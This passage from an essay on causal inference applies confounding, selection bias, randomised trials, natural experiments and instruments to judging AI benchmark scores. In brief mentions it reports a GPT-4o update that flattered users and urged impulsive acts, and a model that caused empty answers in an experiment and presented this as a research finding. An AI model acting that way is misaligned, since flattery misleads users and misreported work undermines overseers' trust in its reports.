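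Results from rejected systems would be better still. A company could choose a few of them at random and have them draft answers for staff to check, without sending the drafts to customers. In the example, about 10% of these systems would succeed, giving a success rate of 40% for all systems with low capability and the correct effect of +20. If the company tried only the most promising rejects, $x$ would be too high and the effect of capability would look too small.

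Records of unreleased models would also help readers interpret published scores. A count of the variants tested would let a reader apply Yang and Chen's method, although they would also want evidence that the developer fixed the list before seeing any results. The variants' scores would be more useful, because their spread shows how much of a gain is likely to be luck. If 27 variants on Arena each had 3,000 votes and their ratings had a standard deviation of about 6 points, luck alone could explain the differences. If the standard deviation were 20, most of the winner's advantage would probably be real. A developer could instead have its chosen model retested on new questions, which would remove the luck from the published score without revealing anything about the rejected variants.

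## Can a confounded score still be a good guide to choosing a model?

Ramos's strongest argument is that drafters seem to choose well using card statistics they know are biased. A company buying a model could reason the same way. Contamination, selection and luck distort the scores, but the company only has to pick the better model, which it can do without knowing how much better that model is.

### When a biased comparison gives the right answer

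Suppose the company finds records from other businesses that used one of the two models to answer letters. The difference between the two success rates is the sum of an effect and a bias:

$$P(Y=1 \mid A=\text{first}) - P(Y=1 \mid A=\text{second}) = e + b$$

Here $e$ is the effect of choosing the first model rather than the second, and $b$ is the bias added by confounding and selection. A company that picks the model with the better record chooses correctly whenever $e + b$ has the same sign as $e$. If the first model is 5 points better, a bias of +30 makes the estimate 35, seven times the true effect, but the company still picks the better model. A bias of −6 makes the estimate −1, so the company picks the worse one.

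In the example of the 200 AI systems with and without extra training, the effect was −5 and the bias +30, so anyone who followed the naive difference of +25 chose wrongly. An effect of +15 with a bias of +10 would have produced the same +25, and following it would have been right. We can't tell these cases apart from the records alone.

There is at least a limit to the damage. The bias can reverse the sign only if it is larger than the effect, and the effect is what the company loses by choosing wrongly, so the loss can't exceed the bias. The same reasoning works for many options. If option $i$ has a recorded rate of $\mu_i + b_i$, where $\mu_i$ is its true rate, and the company picks $i$ when $j$ is really the best, then

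$$\mu_j - \mu_i \le b_i - b_j$$

When scores are used to compare options, bias matters only if it differs between them. 17Lands players win about 55% of their games instead of 50%, but a drafter can still compare two cards if this raises both cards' win rates equally. Likewise, a buyer who wanted only the ranking of models could ignore a leak that added five points to every model's score.

When the models differ in price, an overestimate can lead to the wrong choice even if its sign is right. Suppose the first model costs so much more that it is worth buying only for a gain of at least 3 points. The estimate then has to fall on the same side of 3 as the true effect. If the true effect is +1 and the bias is +10, the estimate is +11, and the company would pay extra for a model that isn't worth the money.

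### Large biased records against a small experiment

Businesses have a similar problem when deciding which customers should see an advertisement. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) points out that such decisions can be accurate even when the effect estimates are not. *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning* (2025), by the same researchers, works out when confounded data lead to better decisions than experimental data.

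An experiment removes confounding, but if it is small, chance can push its estimate to the wrong side of zero. Suppose again that the first model is 5 points better. A trial in which each model answers about 160 letters has a standard error of about 5 points. Records of about 4,000 letters for each model have a standard error of about 1 point. If the estimates are normally distributed, the results are:

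| Evidence | Average estimate | Standard error | Chance of picking the worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial, no bias | +5 | 5 | 16% |
| Large records that understate the effect by 3 | +2 | 1 | 2% |
| Large records that understate the effect by 6 | −1 | 1 | 84% |
| Large records that overstate the effect by 3 | +8 | 1 | Almost 0% |

Fernández-Loría and Provost's theorem covers all of these cases. Let $m$ be the distance between the true effect and the threshold for acting, and let $s$ be how far confounding pulls the average estimate back towards the threshold or past it. Let $\gamma$ be the variance of the estimate from the records divided by the variance of the estimate from the experiment. The records lead to better decisions if

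$$\frac{s}{m} < 1 - \sqrt{\gamma}$$

When the records understate the effect by 3, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.8, so the records are a better guide than the trial. When they understate it by 6, the left side is 1.2, and no quantity of data can help, because more records would only make the company more confident in the wrong model. When confounding exaggerates the better model's advantage, $s$ is negative, and the records are the better guide even if they are no larger than the trial.

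The researchers checked how often this happens in 7,700 simulated datasets from a 2016 competition in causal inference. They added hidden bias to the data and compared the resulting decisions with those based on simulated experiments. With 4,000 cases of each kind, the biased data did at least as well in about 22% of datasets when the bias raised the average effect by half, about 11% when it lowered the effect by half, and about 1% when it cancelled the effect completely. The experiments therefore usually led to better decisions when the sizes were equal. The biased data did better against smaller experiments.

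Experiments also give some people the worse option at random. In the datasets where this loss could change the answer, when the bias was half the average effect, the median break-even point was about 30 further decisions per participant. At that rate, an experiment on 4,000 people would make up for this loss only if it improved about 120,000 later decisions.

In these simulations, Fernández-Loría and Provost added the same bias to everyone's estimated effect within a dataset, which favored biased data because the bias couldn't change who appeared to benefit most. Competing AI models are unlikely to have equal biases, since their developers train and test them differently.

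### When the ranking survives

A company with a router has to decide which letters to send to its larger model, so it needs to know which letters would benefit most. A bias that varies between letters could put them in the wrong order, but Fernández-Loría and Provost give conditions under which the order is still correct.

In the earlier router example, the larger model improved results by 20 points on hard letters and 5 points on easy ones. Hard letters also did worse with the smaller model. Suppose the router can judge difficulty but its logs don't record it. By the theorem, the ranking survives if the larger model handles fewer than half the letters of every recorded kind. The hidden difference in difficulty between the two models' letters is greatest where the larger model is used least, so the logs understate its benefit most for the letters that benefit least. If the larger model handled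 most letters, the bias would work in the opposite direction and could reverse the ranking.

The theorem also assumes that difficulty has a linear effect on results, and that the recorded variables don't push the ranking in the opposite direction from the hidden one. Fernández-Loría and Provost suggest ways to look for violations in the data, but passing these checks doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

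Fernández-Loría and Provost's advertising example shows how well a biased model can do. The company Criteo showed advertisements at random in an experiment with almost 14 million users, and the advertisements raised the share of users who visited a website by 1.03 percentage points. The researchers removed selected users from the half of the data they used for training, which left about 6.3 million users and raised the naive estimate of this effect to 4.08 points. They then trained one model on these biased records and another on 50,000 users from the experiment. Except when the advertiser wanted to reach only a small fraction of users, the biased model was generally better at choosing whom to target, but the researchers needed the randomised data to find this out.

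People can choose well without estimating effects. Fernández-Loría and Provost's *Causal Classification* shows that when outcomes and effects are correlated and data are scarce, a prediction of the outcome can be a better guide to whom to treat than an estimate of the effect. Card win rates and benchmark scores are predictions of this kind, so the fact that they don't measure an effect isn't by itself a reason to ignore them.

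Dean Eckles, who wrote a commentary on Fernández-Loría and Provost's 2021 paper, thinks the main distinction is between estimates used for one purpose and estimates used for many. This is a serious problem for public leaderboards because people use them for many purposes. A bias in a ranking may be harmless to a company choosing a model to answer letters but mislead a hospital or bank with different needs and prices.

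### Is choosing a model like drafting a card?

Ramos's example is favourable to biased data in ways that have little to do with how certain the arrow is:

| | Card in a booster draft | Model for answering letters |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | One card from a visible pack of at most 15 | A model, a price and a way of using it |
| Rules | Fixed and known, with random shuffling | Nobody knows exactly how ability becomes good letters |
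| What the numbers measure | Wins in the same game | Answers to test questions |
| Repetitions | About 45 picks in each draft | Perhaps one choice a year |
| Feedback | At most nine matches later | Over months, and some errors go unnoticed |
| Cost of an error | A slightly weaker deck | Thousands of wrong answers |
| Who gains from inflated numbers | Practically nobody | The model's developer |

The most important difference is probably that a card's win rate comes from the game the drafter is about to play, whereas a benchmark test may not resemble the buyer's job. A closer equivalent to the win rate would be a website that collected results from companies using each model for customers' letters, though those results would be confounded too.

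Incentives matter almost as much. Developers earn money from high scores, whereas nobody earns money by making a common red card look strong, so the errors in the card's win rate come mostly from how people play. If two models are close, a small bias is enough to reverse their order, and the developer of the weaker model has a good reason to introduce that bias.

Repetition helps less than it seems to, because a guide that is right 60% of the time has the same average benefit per decision whether somebody uses it once or 45 times. Repetition does make bad luck less important and give a community of players many chances to find out that a guide is bad. But an individual drafter learns very little from feedback on one pick, because detecting a card that adds one percentage point to the win rate would take about 20,000 matches with the card and 20,000 without it.

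A company could do better here. If it receives 100,000 letters a year, a model that is 5 percentage points less accurate will get 5,000 more of them wrong, and a careful comparison of a few thousand answers would probably reveal the difference. But a company that uses only one model and doesn't check its answers has no such comparison.

The draft is therefore good evidence that biased numbers can guide choices, but only weak evidence that benchmark scores do. Stronger evidence would require comparing benchmark scores with results.

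### Do rankings carry over to new tasks?

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2025 competition in which 149 teams entered AI agents for maintaining industrial equipment. The organisers ranked entries on a public leaderboard and again on hidden tasks. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.69 for 20 teams in the planning part and −0.13 for 13 teams in the execution part.

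A correlation of 0.69 is useful. If scores are normally distributed, the two rankings would put a random pair of teams in the same order about 75% of the time. The scores themselves carried over less well than the ranking, since the average planning score fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tasks. The 20 teams also had only eight different public scores, so many were tied.

The execution result is almost uninformative. With 13 teams, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to +0.45, so the ranking could be harmful or moderately helpful. If the organisers included only teams with high public scores, selection may also have made the correlation lower than among all entrants.

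Patel and colleagues want leaderboards to rank systems partly by how well their position holds up on new tasks. They propose testing this on held-out tasks of the same kind, on a different kind of equipment, and on the same tasks with altered wording or irrelevant details. They would count correlations below 0.85 on at least two of these tests as support for their view that current leaderboards are inadequate. That standard is demanding for a buyer, because a ranking with a correlation of 0.69 fails it but is still better than guessing. They also cite a study of six agent benchmarks whose rankings had correlations between 0.32 and 0.85. All of these are positive, though the lowest would put only about 60% of pairs in the same order.

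None of this is evidence about deployment, because a hidden test is still a test. If a ranking fails on one, there is reason to doubt it, but a ranking that passes may still fail in use.

### The newest models at real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee.

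Both models were also near the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This is modest evidence that benchmarks identify the better models for real work. But Hong and colleagues consider a score of 65% a failure, because a manager would reject or revise every task with that score. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so severely that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented this as a finding about the models it was testing. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

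In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the index, but neither they nor the four other models tested met the employee standard. The index measures which available model is best, but not whether that model is good enough to work alone.

A single overall score can also give the wrong order for a particular job. These are the results for two models that were competing in autumn 2026:

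| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, all benchmarks | 166 | 164 |
| Epoch index, software engineering | 164 | 167 |
| Real-SWE, private company code | Second | First (38.8% solved) |

The index scores come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the last row comes from Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026). Specific Labs licensed private code from businesses and tested models on problems such as billing and taxes. A buyer who wanted a model for programming would have picked GPT-6 Astra based on the overall index, but Fable 5.1 based on the software score. Fable 5.1 did better on the private code.

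This is encouraging for specialised scores, but two models have a 50% chance of falling in the predicted order by luck, and Real-SWE has only ten tasks. The index also isn't precise to two points. Mantell and Stewart put Fable 5.1 at 166 in late October, though still behind GPT-6 Astra.

The pattern may have continued with the next versions. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

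Freelance projects provide evidence across a wider range of ability. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from a test in which human judges decide whether an AI agent's work on each project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test was released. GPT-5.5 later reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. Newer models also have higher benchmark scores, so large gains in scores have accompanied gains in work that a client would accept. Some of the improvement may come from the software around the models, which the testers also upgraded.

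The order is less stable among models of the same generation. Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by a wide margin on the freelance projects, but The College Fix's *Far from human level* reports that GPT-5.5 scored highest on a test of more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, ahead of Fable 5. Neither completed more than a quarter of the tasks correctly. Fable 5 led another test, built from long office projects with thousands of emails, transcripts and other files, but The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that it met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

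### When people use the model

In all of these tests, someone gave a model a task and graded the result. The success of many deployments also depends on what people do with the model's answers, which can make the gap much larger.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever sources they liked. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used them did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. These participants left out important details and didn't always recognise the right suggestion when a model gave it.

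The trial tested models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But it shows why a model with a high score may bring its users no benefit. The score measures what the model can do with complete information, which members of the public may not provide.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers in early 2025. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI tools, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. A company that relied on their impressions would have made the wrong decision about using AI for this kind of work.

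In a February 2026 update, METR reported that returning programmers in a later trial took about 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the results unreliable because some programmers had refused to take part or had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made the benefit look too small. Both trials are evidence about whether to use AI, but they don't show which model to choose because neither compared one model's score with another's.

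*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases in which systems did well on standard measures but were less useful in practice. It distinguishes measures that miss what users need, short-term results that don't last, and averages that hide failures for particular groups. One example is a hospital system for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The system, which isn't a generative model, missed 67% of sepsis cases despite good results in its developer's own testing. The researchers chose their cases to illustrate failure, so the collection shows several ways scores can mislead but can't show how often this happens.

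### How far the buyer can rely on seven points

The seven-point gap is a good guide for our buyer only if the first model would still be ahead without contamination, selection and luck, and if the ability tested matters for letters.

The size of the gap makes a large difference to the first step. Suppose, for illustration, that true differences between models' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, and that distortions are equally likely to favour either model. If both are normally distributed, the chance that the model with the higher published score is really ahead is:

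| Published gap | Distortion of about 4 points | Distortion of about 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 59% | 54% |
| 7 points | 94% | 73% |
| 15 points | Over 99% | 91% |

The columns give the standard deviation of the distortion, which nobody knows for a commercial model. If the buyer has reason to think the first developer inflated its score more than the second did, all these chances are too high.

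The second step depends on the job. The results for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 suggest using a score from similar work instead of an overall index. With such a score, a seven-point gap is a reasonable ground to prefer the higher-scoring model if the choice is easy to reverse and the prices are similar. With a one-point gap, choosing by the score is little better than choosing at random. The scores can also help rule out models that are far behind, since large differences between generations have appeared in freelance work as well as on benchmarks.

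Confounded scores are a poor basis for deciding whether to let the chosen model answer customers without supervision. An average score doesn't show how bad the worst answers are, and one false promise of a refund may cost more than a hundred clumsy replies. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* measured the size of errors by giving ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same instructions 20 times, each time to write a program for the statistical competition that supplied Fernández-Loría and Provost's datasets. Three programs didn't run, eight gave results comparable to those of middling human entrants, and two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations.

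## What has to be added to the arrow before an estimate can be trusted?

A software company is choosing between two coding models and hopes the one with the higher benchmark score will leave fewer defects in its product. Almost every engineer would accept an arrow from the choice of model to defects. But to learn the size of the effect, or even its sign, the company needs a precise question and a comparison that doesn't depend on knowing every confounder.

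A suitable outcome is the number of serious defects that customers report within 90 days, per hundred code changes. The estimand is how much this number would change next year if the company gave its developers model 1 in place of model 2:

$$E[Y(1)] - E[Y(2)]$$

Here $Y(1)$ is the number of defects if developers have model 1, and $Y(2)$ is the number if they have model 2. Some developers may hardly use the model they are given. The company can buy access but can't guarantee use, so it usually wants to know the effect of access.

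### Assigning models at random

The company could toss a coin to decide which model each team gets. Nothing about a team influences the coin, so no confounder, known or unknown, has an arrow into the choice of model. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, explains the consequence in terms of potential outcomes. On average, the teams that got model 1 would have had the same results with model 2 as the teams that actually got model 2:

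$$E[Y(2) \mid A=1] = E[Y(2) \mid A=2]$$

In the earlier example of 200 AI systems, extra training appeared to raise the success rate by 25 points but actually lowered it by 5, because strong teams built most of the systems that received it. If the training had been assigned to 100 of the systems at random, about half of each group would have come from strong teams. The success rates would have been about 50% with the training and 55% without it, so the researcher would have got the right answer without knowing that team strength mattered. Chance could still make the groups uneven, and with 200 systems a typical imbalance in team strength would move the estimate by about 3.5 points. The ordinary margin of error allows for this and shrinks as the experiment grows.

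In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 language models or no AI on tasks such as revising a financial report or preparing slides. For each year of progress in the models, people finished about 8% faster. The quality of the models' unaided work rose with the computation used in training, but the quality of people's work with the models stayed flat. A company that bought a newer model to get better reports might therefore have got reports of the same quality sooner.

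Merali assigned people to models at random, so a difference between two groups is an effect of their models. But Merali's conclusion that computation drove 56% of the gains depends on comparing 13 models whose computation was not randomly assigned and which also differed in other ways.

AI companies run similar experiments, called A/B tests, in which some users get a new version and others keep the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a test of an update to GPT-4o. Users seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The A/B test had measured ratings, preferences and usage, but not sycophancy. Randomisation removes confounding for whatever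 outcome the experimenter measures, but that outcome may be the wrong one. A coding model could likewise help developers finish more changes while adding more defects.

Even with the right outcome, the result may not apply to users who differ from the participants in ways that alter the effect, as Bulbulia warns. If only the company's most experienced teams take part, it may learn little about the effect on its new recruits.

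Later model versions raise a similar doubt. In *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026), a design platform switched to a newer model in the middle of an A/B test of something else. The control group's server error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.3%. The paper doesn't attribute this fall to the new model, because traffic and the season had also changed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping the model version fixed during a trial. That makes the result clearer, but the developer may have replaced the version by the time the company acts on the result.

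People can also decline to take part or hold back some of their tasks, as 30% to 50% of the developers did in the later programming trial by METR (2026). One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. A trial of two models should meet less resistance because everyone keeps an AI tool. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026) objects that testing a new model version measures only the marginal improvement, not the value of the whole tool, but our company wants to know the marginal improvement.

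Finally, developers talk to one another and edit one another's code. If half of a team uses model 1, their changes may cause or prevent defects in the other half's work with model 2. The company should therefore assign each team to a single model, preferably using teams that work on separate parts of the product.

### Testing on new or private tasks

A quicker method is to have both models try to resolve the same 300 old bug reports from the company's private code. Neither model gets an easier set of tasks, and neither can have memorised the fixes, because the company never published them. Real-SWE, the earlier test on licensed business code, is a public example.

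The assumption is that the models can reach the answers only through the ability being tested. According to Angulo and colleagues, keeping a test private blocks only one of five routes by which answers can leak. As discussed earlier, a model may have learned from a question's source documents or from its familiar pattern. It may also know the answer because the event happened before its training ended. For example, a test of predicting which gene causes a disease becomes a test of memory once the discovery is in the training data.

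An AI agent can also find answers during the test itself, for example in a project's version history or on the web. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report the precautions they took in each run, since a benchmark's designers can't vouch for runs they didn't supervise. None of the documents in their audit addressed all five routes.

Even a clean test doesn't show how developers will use the models, and a model that is good at fixing old bugs may not be as good at avoiding new ones.

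### Suspensions, outages and staggered releases

Sometimes an outside event changes who can use a model. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used this suspension to compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, the model most Fable 5 users switched to. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, and Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2%.

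Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The outcome was whether a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, was merged into the project within seven days. In simplified notation, Hua fitted this equation:

$$M = d_i + c_t + b_1 \cdot \text{Before} + b_2 \cdot \text{First} + b_3 \cdot \text{Return} + \text{error}$$

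$M$ is 1 if a request that developer $i$ opened on day $t$ met this deadline, and 0 otherwise. $d_i$ accounts for lasting differences between developers, such as skill, and $c_t$ accounts for anything that affected everyone on a given day. "Before", "First" and "Return" mark requests from Fable 5 users before its release, during its first three days and after its return, with the suspension as the baseline. The estimated effect of access is the average of $b_2$ and $b_3$.

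This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of unknown confounders that stay constant for each developer or affect both groups equally. It assumes that the two groups' merge rates would have changed in parallel without the suspension. A confounder could break this assumption by affecting only Fable 5 users and changing when their access did. Hua considers this unlikely because the government set the dates.

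Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also studied five model upgrades that developers chose for themselves and found a change of −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). These results are evidence against a large benefit, but they don't support a claim as strong as the one in Hua's title. Before its release, Fable 5 users already got about 93% of their requests merged within a week, so a gain of 4 points, which the first interval includes, would have eliminated more than half of the failures. Authors themselves merged 95% of the requests in one sample, so a merge mainly shows that the author was satisfied.

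Outages offer similar comparisons. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used ChatGPT outages to study stock trading. Their university, SMU, reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6% during eight major outages in 2023. The comparison works only if nothing else that affects trading tends to happen during outages. It would fail if, for example, heavy demand caused the outages and tended to come on unusual market days.

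Companies also create natural experiments when they release a tool in some places first. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used Australia as the control, assuming that petitions in all four countries would have followed the same trend without the tool. An Australian election during those weeks could have broken that assumption. This study and the outage study both compare having an AI tool with not having it, so they can't help anyone choose between two models.

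### Using access as an instrument

An instrument is a variable that changes the exposure, affects the outcome only through the exposure, and shares no common cause with the outcome. Suppose our company randomly makes model 1 the default for half of its developers but lets everybody switch. Model 1 makes 80% of the code changes in this half and 30% in the other. The first half has 9 defects per hundred changes and the second has 10. The effect of using model 1 is then

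$$\frac{9 - 10}{0.80 - 0.30} = -2$$

or two fewer defects per hundred changes. The default changed the model for only half of the changes, so their defect rate must have fallen by twice the overall difference. The estimate applies only to those changes, and it assumes that the default never pushed anyone towards the other model. If developers with the new default also got a training course, the course could reduce defects by another route and the calculation would be wrong.

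*Generative AI in Action* (2026) applied this method to an AI assistant for customer service workers at Alibaba. Access was random but didn't guarantee use. Using the assistant lowered the dissatisfaction rate by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of 35%. It had almost no effect on how often customers contacted customer service again within three days, so they may have been happier with the service without getting more of their problems solved.

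The Fable 5 suspension can also serve as an instrument. Among requests that named a model, the share naming Fable 5 was 82.3% in the model's first three days, 0.9% during the suspension and 26.9% afterwards. Access therefore raised use by an average of about 54 points. Dividing the 1.4-point effect by 0.54 gives an effect of about 2.6 points for a request that used Fable 5, close to Hua's estimate of 2.7 (−2.6 to +8.0).

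A router that sometimes picks a model at random would provide an even better instrument for comparing two models. A search found no study that used one this way.

### Checking for hidden bias

A negative control outcome is something that the exposure can't affect but a suspected confounder can. Our company could count recent defects in old code that nobody has touched since either model arrived. Suppose teams with model 1 have 20% fewer defects in new code and 15% fewer in the old code. Model 1 can't have improved code that nobody touched, so these teams were probably already more careful, which may explain much of the 20%.

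Finding no difference in the old code would be less informative, because an unknown confounder might affect only new code. The check also fails if the exposure affects the control, for instance if developers have been using model 1 to repair the old code.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) uses negative controls in experiments where a language model simulates human participants. Changing the experimental condition can also change what kind of person the model imitates, which confounds the comparison. The negative controls are questions to the simulated participants about stable traits, such as demographics, that the condition shouldn't affect. If the answers differ between conditions, the experiment is no longer comparing the same kinds of people.

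A made-up date can serve as a similar check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied how new models affected programmers at one company. A simple before-and-after comparison showed apparent effects for August 2025, when no new model came out. AI use was growing throughout the company, so the comparison would have shown an improvement at any date. The study instead compared AI users with non-users in the same months.

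Hua ran such a check by comparing the weeks before Fable 5's release with the suspension, since nobody had access in either period. Without hidden drift, the difference between the two groups should have stayed the same, but it changed by 2.6 points (interval −6.2 to +1.1). The interval is compatible with no drift, but also with drift several times as large as the 1.4-point effect.

Researchers can disagree about what makes a fair check. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists published more after they began using language models. They dated each scientist's first use to the month when a detector first flagged one of that scientist's papers. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, objected that this tends to select productive months. If a detector flags 10% of papers at random, it has a 10% chance of flagging at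 least one in a month with one paper and a 34% chance in a month with four. In their simulation, this selection alone produced an apparent effect.

In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied that the association was still substantially larger than in a random check with the same flagging rate as the real detector. They also tried methods that avoid the timing problem, and these still found an association, but none in data from before ChatGPT. The reply makes it less likely that the timing problem explains the whole result, but it doesn't rule out other differences between scientists who use language models and those who don't.

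### Reporting rival graphs

In *Credible Causal Inference Beyond Toy Models*, Geraldo Bastías (2024) warns that real studies rarely fit the standard designs exactly, and recommends drawing a graph to show what each study assumes. If specialists disagree about the graph, Bulbulia suggests reporting several and analysing the data separately under each.

Suppose our company has these records for its two models:

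| Tasks | Defects with model 1 | Defects with model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 in 400 changes (5%) | 64 in 800 changes (8%) |
| Hard | 120 in 600 changes (20%) | 50 in 200 changes (25%) |
| All | 140 in 1,000 changes (14%) | 114 in 1,000 changes (11.4%) |

One engineer thinks developers looked at each task first and used model 1 for the hard ones. In this engineer's graph, difficulty is a confounder. The adjustment formula then gives 11 defects per hundred changes with model 1 and 14.8 with model 2, so model 1 prevents 3.8 defects per hundred changes.

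Another engineer thinks access to model 1 encouraged developers to take on harder work. If so, difficulty is partly an effect of the model, and the backdoor condition rules out adjusting for it. If nothing else confounds the comparison, the total effect is 2.6 more defects per hundred changes.

Both engineers accept the arrow from model to defects, but their graphs lead to opposite conclusions. Reporting both graphs lets the company see the dispute and what to find out next, such as whether anybody recorded each task's difficulty before choosing a model. Hua looked for signs that developers gave newer models harder tasks, such as longer task descriptions or more new features, and found none.

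If both graphs omit the same confounder, both estimates can be wrong. The company could add a graph with an unknown confounder and report the bounds or E-values discussed earlier.

### A checklist for one claim

Now suppose a salesperson tells the company, "This model's higher coding score means fewer defects in your product." The salesperson is comparing Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using the scores Hua reports.

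| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who agrees on which arrow? | Practically every engineer would accept arrows from coding ability to the score and from the choice of model to defects. Few would accept that the score itself affects defects once the company has chosen. |
| Which arrows does the claim leave out? | Training on the test task may raise the score. Task difficulty and a team's skill may affect both which model it uses and how many defects it causes. There may also be confounders that nobody has thought of. |
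| What selection occurred? | The seller chose which score to mention. Teams that volunteer for a pilot may be unusual, and customers report only the defects they notice. |
| Which design supports the estimate? | Hua's natural experiment covers public projects. No design yet covers this company's product. |
| What may the company conclude? | Fable 5 did better on the benchmark and is worth a trial. Whether it reduces defects here is unknown. |

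Hua's data include two rough measures of defects. Access to Fable 5 changed the share of requests that somebody undid within 30 days by 0.0 percentage points (interval −0.4 to +0.4). After the five upgrades, the share of requests failing an automated check changed by +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0). Neither result supports the salesperson, but both measures miss a defect that passes the checks and stays in the product until a customer complains. *Beyond Code* (2025) cautions that a short study period may miss broader effects on software development, and Fable 5 was unavailable for only 19 days.

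*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that programmers reverted code changes made with Claude Code 32% less often than changes made by people. The salesperson might quote this figure, but it compares AI with people, not one model with another. Developers may also give AI safer tasks or review its work less closely.

The company could learn more by randomly assigning its teams to the two models for several months and counting defects without knowing which model each team used. If 5% of changes cause a defect with Opus 4.8 and 4% with Fable 5, a trial needs about 6,700 changes per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would require about 11,400 changes per model. Both figures are too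 low if changes by the same team tend to have similar results. With only 1,000 changes per model, the margin of error would be about 1.8 percentage points, so a finding of "no significant difference" would not rule out a useful benefit.

If the trial covered enough changes and found reported defect rates of 4% and 5%, the company could say that giving these teams this version of Fable 5 reduced reported defects by about one per hundred changes. It couldn't say that the higher benchmark score was the reason, because the models also differ in speed, usage limits and abilities the benchmark doesn't measure.
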